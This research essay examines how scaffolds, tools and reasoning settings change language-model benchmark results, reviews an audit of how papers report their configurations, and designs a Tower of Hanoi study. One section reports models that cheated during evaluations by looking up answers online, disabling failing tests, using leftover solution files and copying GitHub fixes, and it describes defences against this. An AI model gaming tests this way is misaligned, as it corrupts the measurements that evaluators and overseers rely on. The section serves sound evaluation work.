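A difference in score between two scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs in the same scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* measured both. In its simulated customer-service tests, changing the scaffold affected GPT-4o most, which solved 10 of 15 tasks in one scaffold and 6 in another. When the researchers then reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same tasks with the same scaffold and settings, its score rose from 11 to 13.

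The models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling should have added little variation. But another language model played the customer, and a small difference in one reply can change the rest of a conversation.

If a fraction $d$ of tasks change result between two identical runs, with changes equally likely in either direction, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about

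$$\sqrt{d/n}$$

for $n$ tasks. In the customer-service rerun, $d$ was 2/15 and $n$ was 15, which gives 9.4 points, or 1.4 tasks. A four-task swing is larger than that, but it was also the largest of 18 possible comparisons, from three models and six pairs of scaffolds. No model's best and worst scaffolds differed significantly. There is slightly better evidence in the overall pattern, because the ReAct scaffold came last for all three models. If scaffolds made no difference, one of the four would come last every time in about one experiment out of 16.

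At the same rate of change, a test with 50 tasks would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so an 8-point gap like MiniMax's could easily be noise. Reducing the standard deviation to 2 points would take about 330 tasks. But a single rerun of 15 tasks gives only a rough estimate of $d$, and the rate will vary with the model and the benchmark.

More detailed scoring also reduces noise. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026) tested nine models on 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet. An automated grader checked each result against about 150 criteria and gave partial credit. Over three runs in OpenCode, each model's score had a standard deviation of only 1 to 2 points, and the models ranked in the same order every time.

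These repeat runs show that the OpenCode scores were stable, but not whether they would be similar in another scaffold.

### Why the results differ

The studies compared very different sets of scaffolds. Dan and colleagues used three general coding agents, all of which let the model choose when to inspect a project, edit it and run tests. SEAL and Claude Code differ more, because SEAL is a common interface for every model and Claude Code is a product that Anthropic develops for its own models. The specialised and general-purpose scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard differed even more. These results don't contradict one another, but none gives a typical scaffold effect that would apply elsewhere.

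The work put into a scaffold also affects a model's results. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, based on how long it would take a skilled person. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less effort on the others. METR treats its published estimates as reasonable lower bounds. Some of the difference between two models' estimates could come from this uneven effort. Starace originally modelled his planner–actor–rater scaffold on METR's "triframe" agent, but the two differ so much that he renamed his, so his results are not evidence of how METR's scaffold performs.

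Differences between scaffolds also look smaller when success rates are near 100%. Kimi K3's score rose only 1.7 points, from 96.0% to 97.7%, but the model failed about 40% fewer tasks. The same change in log-odds would raise a score of 50% to about 64%, and Inkling's change would raise it to 67%. On 51 of the hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of almost 22 points. That sample is small, but it suggests that the scaffold might have mattered more on a harder benchmark.

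Averages can hide effects that go in opposite directions. In the GAIA comparison of the two planning scaffolds, the version with the rater scored 3 points higher on average across the five models, but it raised Haiku's score by 26 points and lowered Gemini's by 11. Dan and colleagues found an interaction between model and scaffold that was slightly larger than the scaffold's main effect, mostly because Pi worked poorly with Inkling.

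In the customer-service study, the scaffold explained 2.9% of the variance and the model 0.8%, whereas on SWE-Bench Pro V2 the model explained more than the scaffold. One likely reason for the difference is that the three customer-service models had similar scores. Whether scaffolds appear to matter more than models therefore depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers chose.

Changing the scaffold can change scores without changing the ranking. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which absolute scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed, but the order of the systems stayed stable. Changes in scores still matter for claims about absolute ability.

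### What agent comparisons leave open about single-pass tests

None of these comparisons included a condition without tools, which would have made little sense for most of the tasks. A model can't repair a software project without access to its files, and Starace chose GAIA because its questions require repeated actions. In all nine combinations that Dan and colleagues tested, the model could read files, run code and see the results before continuing. The similar scores show that the choice among the three scaffolds mattered little on average, but not how much the model benefited from having these abilities.

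Giving a model tools can make a much larger difference, as it did on Koplow, Galanti and Poggio's hidden-rule problems, but on some tasks tools barely help. A small gap among coding agents can't be used to predict how large the effect of adding tools will be.

Small gaps do support a narrower generalisation. If a model gets about the same score in several quite different coding agents, its score in another agent of the same kind will probably be similar, at least on similar tasks. The argument is stronger when the agents differ in ways that might matter. Mini-swe-agent's single tool and 30-second limit make it a more useful comparison with OpenCode than a near-copy of OpenCode would be. Agent studies don't provide this kind of support for a single-pass score, however many agents they include.

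Nearly equal total scores are poor evidence that a model solves the same tasks in both scaffolds. GLM-5.3 failed 28 of the 642 tasks in mini-swe-agent but solved 21 of those 28 in Pi. It also failed 15 tasks in Pi that it solved in mini-swe-agent. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the two total scores differed by less than a point.

Dan and colleagues counted one attempt per task in each scaffold, so nobody can tell how many of the 21 successes came from the change of scaffold and how many from a second try. Either way, three-quarters of the failures in mini-swe-agent were on tasks that GLM-5.3 could do.

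## How published papers describe their configurations and word their claims

Readers of *The Illusion of Thinking* can find out that the models had no tools and take that into account. Many papers on language models omit such details, and about half word their conclusions as claims about AI in general. The main evidence for this is an audit in *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), posted in May and revised in September.

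The audit searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, using terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 records. Of these, 18,574 qualified because they tested at least one named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. The audit focuses on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, but more than a third of the papers are from other fields. Most of the papers don't test reasoning models, so the audit mainly describes reporting practices in the wider literature on language models.

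A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and recorded the models, the settings and the scope of the conclusion. It also read the full text of the 4,766 papers for which the researchers could get it. To check DeepSeek's coding, Gringras and Salahshoor each coded a sample of 450 papers. On whether a conclusion was class-level, the two researchers' agreement was 0.76 and DeepSeek's agreement with their final labels was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another language model settled the two researchers' disagreements under Gringras's direction, so the final labels were not fully independent of the researchers or of language models.

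### How many conclusions are about "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make class-level claims, with a 95% interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. DeepSeek itself gave that label to only about 42%. But in the checked sample it found only about three-quarters of the class-level abstracts, and it wrongly labelled about 5% of the others. If $\pi$ is the true share, then roughly

$$0.42 = 0.75\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi),$$

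which gives $\pi \approx 0.53$. The researchers used a more elaborate version of this correction.

The estimate stays close to half, but it depends somewhat on whose judgement counts as correct. It would be 50.2% with one coder's labels alone and 58.6% with the other's. The sample contained only two papers from outside the five main fields, so there is almost no direct check on that part of the literature. Leaving those papers uncorrected would lower the estimate to 48.5%.

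Class-level claims have become more common. The odds that an abstract contains one rose by a factor of 1.23 per year (interval 1.19 to 1.27), enough to raise a share of 45% to about 50% in one year. By the human labels, the share of sampled papers with such claims also rose, from 42.4% in 2022–2024 to 59.9% in 2025–2026. DeepSeek was about equally accurate in both periods, so a change in its errors probably doesn't explain the trend.

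The audit gives the same class-level label to a paper that tested many leading models and a paper that tested one old model with a single prompt. The 52.5% is therefore the share of conclusions with broad wording, and some of those conclusions may be supported by broad evidence.

*Measuring what Matters*, a review of benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), seems to contradict this picture. In it, 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and judged about 96% of the papers' claims to be consistent with the scope of the definition they used.

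But the reviewers compared each claim with the paper's own definition of what it measured. A paper could define reasoning broadly, test it in a single pass, draw a conclusion about reasoning in general and still meet their standard. Their questionnaire had no question about tools, scaffolds or reasoning modes. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

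Bean and colleagues discuss the use of a calculator in their worked example, GSM8K. The benchmark's creators gave their model one because arithmetic slips could obscure how well it reasoned. Other evaluators may not, and their scores could differ for that reason alone. Bean and colleagues suggest having the model answer with a mathematical expression, which the grading software would evaluate. Every model would then get the same help with arithmetic, whatever its scaffold.

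### What papers say about their settings

The disclosure rates in *Frontier Lag* have different denominators because some settings do not apply to every paper. A paper on a model without a reasoning mode, for example, has no reasoning setting to report.

| What the paper states | Where | Papers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether reasoning was on | Abstract | 1,044 whose main model has a reasoning mode | 2.2% |
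| Whether reasoning was on | Full text | 524 whose main model has a reasoning mode | 21.2% |
| Tool use | Full text | Those whose main model can use tools | 5.6% |
| Prompting strategy | Full text | Those to which it applies | 71.9% |
| Date of the tests | Full text | 4,757 that DeepSeek could process | 18.4% |
| Every setting that applies | Full text | 3,052 whose model and means of access the researchers could classify | 1.2% |

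The first two rows cover different sets of papers. The list of reasoning models used for abstracts left out GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the one for full texts included them. A second version of the abstract count, with 1,224 papers, also gave 2.2%. (The paper's own summary says 3.2%, but 23 out of 1,044 is 2.2%.)

The last row covers up to six settings: reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, use of several agents, and prompting strategy. Only 36 papers reported every setting that applied to them. None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers did. The share of papers reporting every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor say that papers rarely describe scaffolds, but they give no separate percentage in the main text. Tool use had the lowest reporting rate of the settings they measured.

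The low rate in abstracts is unsurprising because they are short. The full-text figures are more worrying, since almost four in five papers on reasoning models didn't say whether the model was reasoning. A reader comparing two such papers may not know whether they tested the same model in the same mode.

When a paper doesn't mention tools, it is harder to tell whether the model had them. If the researcher sent single prompts through an API, the model probably had no tools, and the researcher may have thought this too obvious to mention. But if the researcher typed questions into a chat product that can search the web, the reader can't tell whether it searched. The 5.6% is the share of papers that mention tools, so it doesn't measure how many models had them.

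Smaller audits in medicine found similar omissions. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) examined 159 papers from medical journals ranked in the top tenth. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, 96.9% gave the model's version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompts and 6.3% reported on web access. About half gave the date of their queries, a far higher share than *Frontier Lag* found, possibly because top journals have stricter reporting standards.

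*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, an audit of 246 radiology studies, found that every study named its model but only 27.6% gave the exact version. Ko and colleagues found 96.9%, and the difference probably depends on how precise a version has to be to count. "GPT-4", for example, covers several releases that could give different results.

Researchers can try to get better performance from a chatbot by testing different prompts before a study. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* reviewed 137 studies of health advice from chatbots, and 136 didn't describe doing this. Some of the researchers may have done it without reporting it.

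### Papers that fail on several counts

*Frontier Lag* also combines three weaknesses into a *compound failure rate*. A paper counts as a compound failure if all of these are true:

- **The model was well behind the best one available.** It was at least 12 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. This is about one model generation.
- **The paper had a weakness in elicitation.** One of three was enough: using a basic prompt or default effort when a scaffolded alternative existed, not saying whether reasoning was on, or not saying whether the model had tools.
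- **The conclusion was hard to interpret.** It was class-level, and the paper had no comparison with human performance.

The researchers expected a human comparison in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning. They found 790 compound failures among the 8,921 papers in these fields that they could classify, or 8.9%. Changing the definition changes this rate a great deal:

| Definition | Compound failures | Rate |
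|---|---|---|
| Main definition, four fields | 790 of 8,921 | 8.9% |
| Main definition, all papers | 790 of 17,915 | 4.4% |
| Either a class-level conclusion or no human comparison is enough | 2,841 of 7,717 | 36.8% |
| All three elicitation weaknesses required | 1 of 9,434 | 0.01% |

The denominators vary because some papers lacked the information a definition required. Gringras and Salahshoor describe the 8.9% as conservative because their tests for the model's lag and the conclusion are strict. But papers can easily fail the elicitation test, which must also rely mostly on abstracts because the researchers had full text for far fewer than 8,921 papers. A paper that described its tools only in the methods section could therefore be counted as not mentioning them.

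Most papers don't say when their tests took place, which the researchers needed to know to calculate how far each model was behind the best one available. The researchers usually assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, which puts the median paper 10.45 points behind. Assuming no delay raises the gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year's delay lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may also be more careful than average in other ways, but the typical gap is still uncertain.

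### The 12% calculation

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how several weak settings might add up. They start with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and apply nine successive downgrades. Each leaves a fraction $G_k$ of the previous score, so the fraction left at the end is

$$G_{\text{total}} = \prod_{k=1}^{9} G_k \approx 0.12.$$

The final score is about 9.9%. Small losses can compound this way. If each of nine changes left 90% of the previous score, only about 39% of the original score would remain.

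The 9.9% figure is calculated, since nobody ran a model with all nine downgrades. Only three of the factors come from direct comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, and each of those comparisons also changes the model, first from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4, then to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The calculation therefore attributes some of the difference between newer and older models to settings. The researchers estimated the other six factors from the closest published results they could find. Their figure for removing tools comes from comparing different companies' models in the same scaffold rather than from taking tools away from one model.

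Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent. In one version of the calculation, the model keeps 53% of its score without a good scaffold and 69% without tools, which gives $0.53 \times 0.69 = 0.37$ without both. But if the model can't use tools without the scaffold, the 53% figure already includes the loss from removing tools, and the right figure for both is 0.53. The researchers acknowledge that one setting can partly compensate for another.

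The true loss could also be larger, as it was on Koplow, Galanti and Poggio's hardest hidden-rule problems, so a 12% figure from one software benchmark can't be used to correct published scores in general.

### What the audit leaves unknown

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so they can't say how many of the conclusions are wrong. A paper may test an old model with a poor prompt, draw a conclusion about "AI" and still be right. The conclusion is especially likely to be right if the model succeeded, since newer models with better settings can probably do the same task. A failure is weaker evidence about what newer or better-equipped models would do.

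The audit found no evidence that negative conclusions come mainly from outdated models. Models in papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the best available model than those in papers with positive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This test compared the models' overall capability and did not consider whether they had tools.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that, in two large subject areas, their search found about 60% of the relevant papers published from 2023 onwards. They had full text for only 25.7% of the included papers, and half of those were in medicine. The disclosure rates for tools and reasoning may therefore differ in the rest of the literature. They also propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, but haven't measured whether using it would change how authors word their claims.

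No audit has counted how often researchers test a reasoning model in a single pass and then generalise to all reasoning models. The figures do give a rough lower bound on how often papers make class-level claims without mentioning tools. Suppose that 52.5% of papers on models able to use tools make class-level claims, as in the literature as a whole. Since only 5.6% of papers on these models mention tool use, at least $52.5 - 5.6 = 46.9\%$ would make such claims without mentioning it. Many of them probably used a single pass, but the papers don't include enough detail to count how many.

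## How to test more configurations before generalising

A researcher who wants to make a broader claim about a model has to run it in more than one configuration. Even if a paper reports every setting, readers can't tell how the model would have done under settings nobody tried. For example, if the model fails a puzzle in a single pass without tools, they can't tell whether tools would have helped.

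### What existing guidance says about tools and scaffolds

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Four items cover reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tool use and scaffolding, and the last covers whether a paper's conclusions match its evidence. But to avoid automatic rejection by a journal, a paper would have to give only the exact model version, the reasoning mode and the kind of claim it makes, such as whether the claim concerns the best available models. A companion specification instead requires the model version and the test date. Neither minimum requires a paper to mention tools, and the two researchers have not yet reconciled the rules.

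Zhang and colleagues accept two designs for comparing models. In a "locked-harness" test, every model runs in the same scaffold, and the ranking holds only for that scaffold. In a "factorial" test, researchers vary both model and scaffold, then report how much each matters and how often the ranking reverses. Zhang and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard as an example of the locked design, but it falls between the two because it hasn't run every model in every scaffold.

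The newest official guidance is *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It gives the most detail on prompts, settings and record-keeping. It does not cover tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to them too. For advice on scaffolds, it refers readers to METR's example protocol and to a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST introduced that draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is voluntary and covers agent systems as well as language models.

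According to the International Network, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that test results carry over to real conditions. A developer whose customers use its models with tools could hardly demonstrate external validity with single-pass tests alone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats tools and scaffolds as part of elicitation. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as giving a model a command line or internet access, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. It reports that members of the International Network agree that evaluators should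 test whole systems and not just models, but haven't settled on how.

Neither VERSIO-AI nor the International Network's document specifies which configurations a given claim requires. A researcher has to work that out from the claim.

### Write the conclusion first

Before running any tests, the researcher should write down the claim the study is meant to support, including the models, tasks, configurations and date. "Reasoning models cannot solve long puzzles" doesn't specify a configuration, so it covers all of them. "Without tools, these models cannot write out long solutions in one pass" requires only single-pass tests. "Customers cannot rely on these models for long puzzles" requires tests in the products customers use.

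The International Network also advises evaluators to define the tested ability precisely in advance, state what the definition leaves out, and measure the ability's components separately. For a puzzle, the components might be understanding the rules, finding a method, and carrying it out.

The International Network also counts an unusually demanding form of preregistration as best practice. Evaluators write and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start work with the model. They therefore have to decide what each possible pattern of results would mean before they favour any one interpretation.

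Researchers who make a negative claim should also state in advance which result would refute it. A single verified success refutes "cannot", while "cannot reliably" needs a threshold, such as 90% success in any configuration the claim covers. Without a rule set beforehand, it's easy to dismiss an awkward success as the tool's work.

The other commitment is to set a limit on elicitation effort and record how many prompts and scaffold versions the researcher tried, how many hours and tokens they used, and which versions failed. A reported failure to get a model to do something means little unless readers know whether the researcher tried for an hour or a month. AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A researcher could therefore set the limit to match a particular user, such as a skilled programmer with a week to spare, and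 say so in the paper.

### Choose configurations that differ in kind

Each added configuration should remove a different possible cause of failure, which a second or third similar coding agent would not do.

| Configuration | What it changes | What a success would suggest if the model failed in a single pass |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Nothing (this is the baseline) | Not applicable |
| Larger token budget, or several attempts | Room to work, or more chances | The model ran out of space or made a random slip |
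| Code execution | The interpreter carries out the steps | The model can state a method but makes errors when following it |
| Tools with preserved reasoning | The model sees results and keeps its plans | The model needed feedback, or lost track of its plan |
| The developer's own scaffold | Everything the product adds | Customers can get better results than the single pass indicates |
| Decomposition with checking | The researcher splits up the task, and software compares answers | The model can do each step but not the whole sequence |

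The researcher should run the same models on the same problems in every configuration. Otherwise, a difference in results between two configurations may be due to different models or problems.

The International Network recommends always using the same scoring, but says that whether prompts and settings should be identical depends on the goal. If a prompt works well for one model but poorly for another, the second model's score is a poor measure of what it can do. Tests meant to support a claim about ability should therefore give each model a prompt that works for it and use the same grader for all of them.

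Several attempts may not require any extra runs. If a model succeeds in $c$ of $n$ independent single attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If a model succeeds in three of 30 attempts, the estimated chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 43%. A correct attempt among the five counts as success for a working system only if the system can identify it without the answer key. For Tower of Hanoi, a short program that checks the rules is enough.

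### Tune on some problems and test on others

A researcher who adjusts a scaffold until it does well on the test problems may have fitted it only to those problems. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three separate sets of problems: two to five for trying things out by hand, 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

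Those percentages can leave very few problems for the final score, such as 10 to 15 on a 50-task benchmark. With one run per task, the score of a model that succeeds half the time would then have a standard error of 13 to 16 percentage points, too large to detect most of the differences among coding agents. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets matters more. When a program can generate new problems, as it can for most puzzles, the researcher can make each set as large as needed.

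METR was stricter when it measured how much its own elicitation had helped. It used a mixture of new tasks, different from the suite it had used while improving its scaffold.

Researchers should spend about equal effort tuning each configuration. If a researcher spends two weeks on the agent and ten minutes on the single-pass prompt, the gap between their scores will partly reflect the difference in tuning. A small pilot run helps expose faults unrelated to ability, such as a cut-off prompt or a grader that rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format. The researcher should fix these and rerun the affected problems.

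Each combination of model and configuration needs repeated runs, even at temperature zero, because the way the provider processes requests can still change the results. When many combinations are tested, the highest score is probably due partly to chance, so the researcher should rerun that combination on new problems before reporting its score as the best the model can do.

The paper should report tokens, money and time for every configuration, since an agent that costs 60 times as much as a single call may be of no use to most people. Canada's innovation department (ISED) goes further in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, arguing that evaluators should disclose enough for others to interpret a result, judge its limits and, where feasible, repeat the test.

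To analyse the results, evaluators can use the statistical models in NIST's report AI 800-3, which separate the sources of variation in benchmark scores. The report demonstrates them on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

### Change one element at a time

Comparing whole configurations can show that a model does better as an agent, but not why. To find out, a researcher can change one element and keep the rest the same. In one example that Zhang and colleagues collected, adding a search assistant to an otherwise identical scaffold raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points. In another, the software company Vercel raised an agent's success rate from 80% to 100% by cutting its tools from 15 to two.

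The search assistant also reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If both models gained about two points from it, their order could change only if they were almost tied or if the comparison gave the assistant to just one of them, and a reader needs to know which.

Changing one element at a time can miss elements that work only together. Here are invented success rates for a model on a long puzzle:

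| | No strategy in the prompt | Strategy in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 20% | 25% |
| Simulator that reports the board | 15% | 90% |

A researcher who started from the single pass and tried each addition separately would conclude that the strategy barely helps and the simulator slightly lowers the score. Together they raise the score by 70 points, from 20 to 90. The interaction is also $(90-15)-(25-20)=70$ points, and the researcher can calculate it only after running all four combinations. Six elements would give 64 combinations, so it makes sense to test only the pairs that might depend on each other.

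### Close off shortcuts that tools create

A model with tools can get the right answer without doing the task. The International Network lists models that searched for benchmark answers online, disabled failing tests or found solution files left in the testing environment. It recommends cutting off the internet where the task doesn't need it, isolating the environment, and using a language model to scan the records for cheating. Evaluators should check the scanner against human judgements on a sample of records, and run the grader somewhere the model can't reach.

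If the claim covers web search, cutting off the internet would change the configuration being tested, so using new problems with no published answers is a better way to keep the model from looking up solutions.

A model that cheats on a task may still be able to do it honestly. The model that copied fixes from GitHub on SWE-bench Pro still solved about two-thirds of those tasks without access to the site, so counting them all as failures would have badly understated its ability. The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun those tasks.

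Whether a shortcut is legitimate depends on the claim. If a model solves a puzzle by calling a ready-made solver in its Python environment, the result shows that the product works but not that the model can write a solver. The researcher should decide which libraries to allow when drafting the claim.

### A new Tower of Hanoi study

Suppose the claim to test is that current reasoning models cannot reliably solve Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. Apple's researchers used only one starting position for each number of disks. A new study could start the disks in a random legal arrangement and ask the model to stack them all on peg C. Ten disks have $3^{10}=59{,}049$ arrangements, so there are plenty for tuning and testing, and a memorised list of moves from the usual start is little help. From a random start, the shortest solution takes an average of

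$$\tfrac{2}{3}(2^n-1)$$

moves, which is 21 for five disks, 170 for eight and 682 for ten. At each size, one of the starts should be Apple's, to allow a direct comparison.

The study would use four current reasoning models from four developers. At least one should have open weights, so that other researchers can read its reasoning and repeat the test on exactly the same model. Each would run in six configurations:

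- **Single pass:** one prompt, no tools, and Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens.
- **Larger budget:** the same prompt with the most tokens the developer allows.
- **Code execution:** a Python interpreter, whose output the model can see and respond to.
- **Simulator:** a tool that accepts up to ten moves at a time and returns the new board or an error. The scaffold keeps the model's reasoning between calls.
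- **Developer's agent:** the developer's own product with its default settings.
- **Decomposition with voting:** a fresh call for every move, with a rule for choosing it. The software accepts a move once it is three votes ahead.

The decomposition needs a rule that works from any position. One such rule gives each disk a target peg, working from the largest disk to the smallest. The largest disk's target is C. If a disk is on its target, the next smaller disk has the same target. If it isn't, the next smaller disk's target is the third peg, which is neither the larger disk's current peg nor its target. The next move takes the smallest disk that isn't on its target to that target. Suppose disk 4 is on C, disk 3 is on B, and disks 1 and 2 are on A. Disk 4 is on its target, so disk 3's target is also C. Disk 3 is on B, so the target for disks 1 and 2 is A, where they already are. The next move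 is disk 3 to C.

At each size, every model would attempt 15 starts twice in each configuration, making 30 runs.

| Part of the study | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 4 models × 6 configurations × 3 sizes × 30 | 2,160 |
| Tests of single elements, eight disks | 4 models × 3 variations × 30 | 360 |
| Tuning, on separate starts | 4 models × 6 configurations × up to 15 | 360 |
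| Rerun of each model's best configuration, ten disks, new starts | 4 models × 30 | 120 |
| Check against Apple's result | DeepSeek-R1 × 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **3,030** |

Before trying new configurations, testers can check their setup with 30 single-pass runs of DeepSeek-R1 on Apple's eight-disk puzzle, using Apple's prompt and settings. The model solved this puzzle in 18.2% of replies in Apple's tests, so it should succeed five or six times. If it never succeeds, the new setup probably differs from Apple's in some way that matters.

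The three variations are the single pass with the rule added to the prompt, the simulator with the rule added, and the simulator with earlier reasoning deleted. Together with the main runs, the first two complete a two-by-two comparison like the invented one. The third tests whether keeping the earlier reasoning matters. Measuring the effect of voting requires no extra runs, because the records of the decomposition runs show how often the first vote was right.

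The number of runs is a poor guide to how many model calls a test needs. A single pass takes one call, but a ten-disk decomposition averages 682 moves, each needing at least three votes, for a total of at least 2,046 calls. The decomposition runs in the main comparison would need more than 300,000 calls. A smaller version could measure the error rate on a random sample of positions and complete only a few full solutions.

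For this study, "reliably" could mean at least 27 successes in 30 runs, and "fails" could mean at most three. If a model never succeeds in 30 independent runs, the researcher can rule out a true success rate above about 10% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out an occasional success. If two runs from the same start always had the same result, the 30 runs would count as only 15, and the limit would rise to 18%.

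Reliable success by any of the four models would refute the claim, except in the decomposition, where the researcher supplies the method. Success there would refute only the narrower claim that the models can't carry out a long procedure step by step. The researcher could draft these sentences in advance, with real names in place of A to D:

| Result with ten disks | Sentence it would support |
|---|---|
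| All four models are reliable in a single pass | "A, B, C and D solved ten-disk puzzles without tools, so the collapse Apple reported in older models does not occur in them at this size." |
| They fail with 64,000 tokens but are reliable with the larger budget | "A, B, C and D needed more than 64,000 tokens to solve ten-disk puzzles reliably in a single pass." |
| They fail in a single pass at both budgets but are reliable with code and in the simulator | "A, B, C and D could not reliably write out ten-disk solutions in one pass, but solved the same puzzles with code or by choosing moves in batches." |
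| They are reliable only with code and in the developers' agents, where they also used code | "A, B, C and D wrote programs that solved ten-disk puzzles, but did not choose the moves reliably themselves in any configuration we tried." |
| They are reliable only in the decomposition | "A, B, C and D could follow a supplied rule one move at a time. We found no configuration in which they solved ten disks reliably by a method of their own." |
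| A and B are reliable with code, but C and D fail with it | "A and B solved ten-disk puzzles with code. C and D did not, after up to 15 tuning runs each." |
| All four fail in all six configurations | "We found no configuration, out of six and after up to 15 tuning runs in each, in which A, B, C or D solved ten disks reliably." |

Failure in every configuration would be surprising, because all the models that Song, Yue and Zhang tested solved the standard puzzle with code. A researcher who gets this result should look for a fault in the setup before publishing.

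None of these sentences is about "reasoning models" in general. If all four models behaved alike, the researcher could add, "We expect other leading reasoning models available in October 2026 to give similar results." Wording this as a prediction tells other researchers what to check. It would still apply only to Tower of Hanoi. To support a broader claim about puzzles or reasoning, the researcher would do better to spend the money on different tasks than on more starting positions. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine agent benchmarks, instead of one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75.

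### With a small budget

A researcher who can't do 3,030 runs could test two models, each in a single pass and again with code, from ten starting positions with eight disks and ten with ten disks. That takes 80 runs. It leaves out four configurations but includes testing with code, which is the most likely to overturn a claim that the models can't solve the puzzle. For a claim about what customers experience, the developer's agent would be a better choice than a bare interpreter.

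Ten runs per combination are enough to detect only large differences. If a model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. So ten failures would support the claim that the model usually fails in that configuration, but not that it can't succeed.

Researchers can sometimes cite published results for a configuration they did not test. For example, if they test models on Tower of Hanoi only in a single pass, they can cite earlier experiments in which models solved the puzzle with code, provided they state that those were different models.

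A researcher who can do only single-pass runs should make a narrower claim. Instead of "reasoning models cannot solve long puzzles", the paper could say, "In October 2026, models A and B solved none of ten ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles in a single pass, with 64,000 tokens and no tools." This sentence belongs in the abstract, since many readers will read no further, and the title should be no broader.
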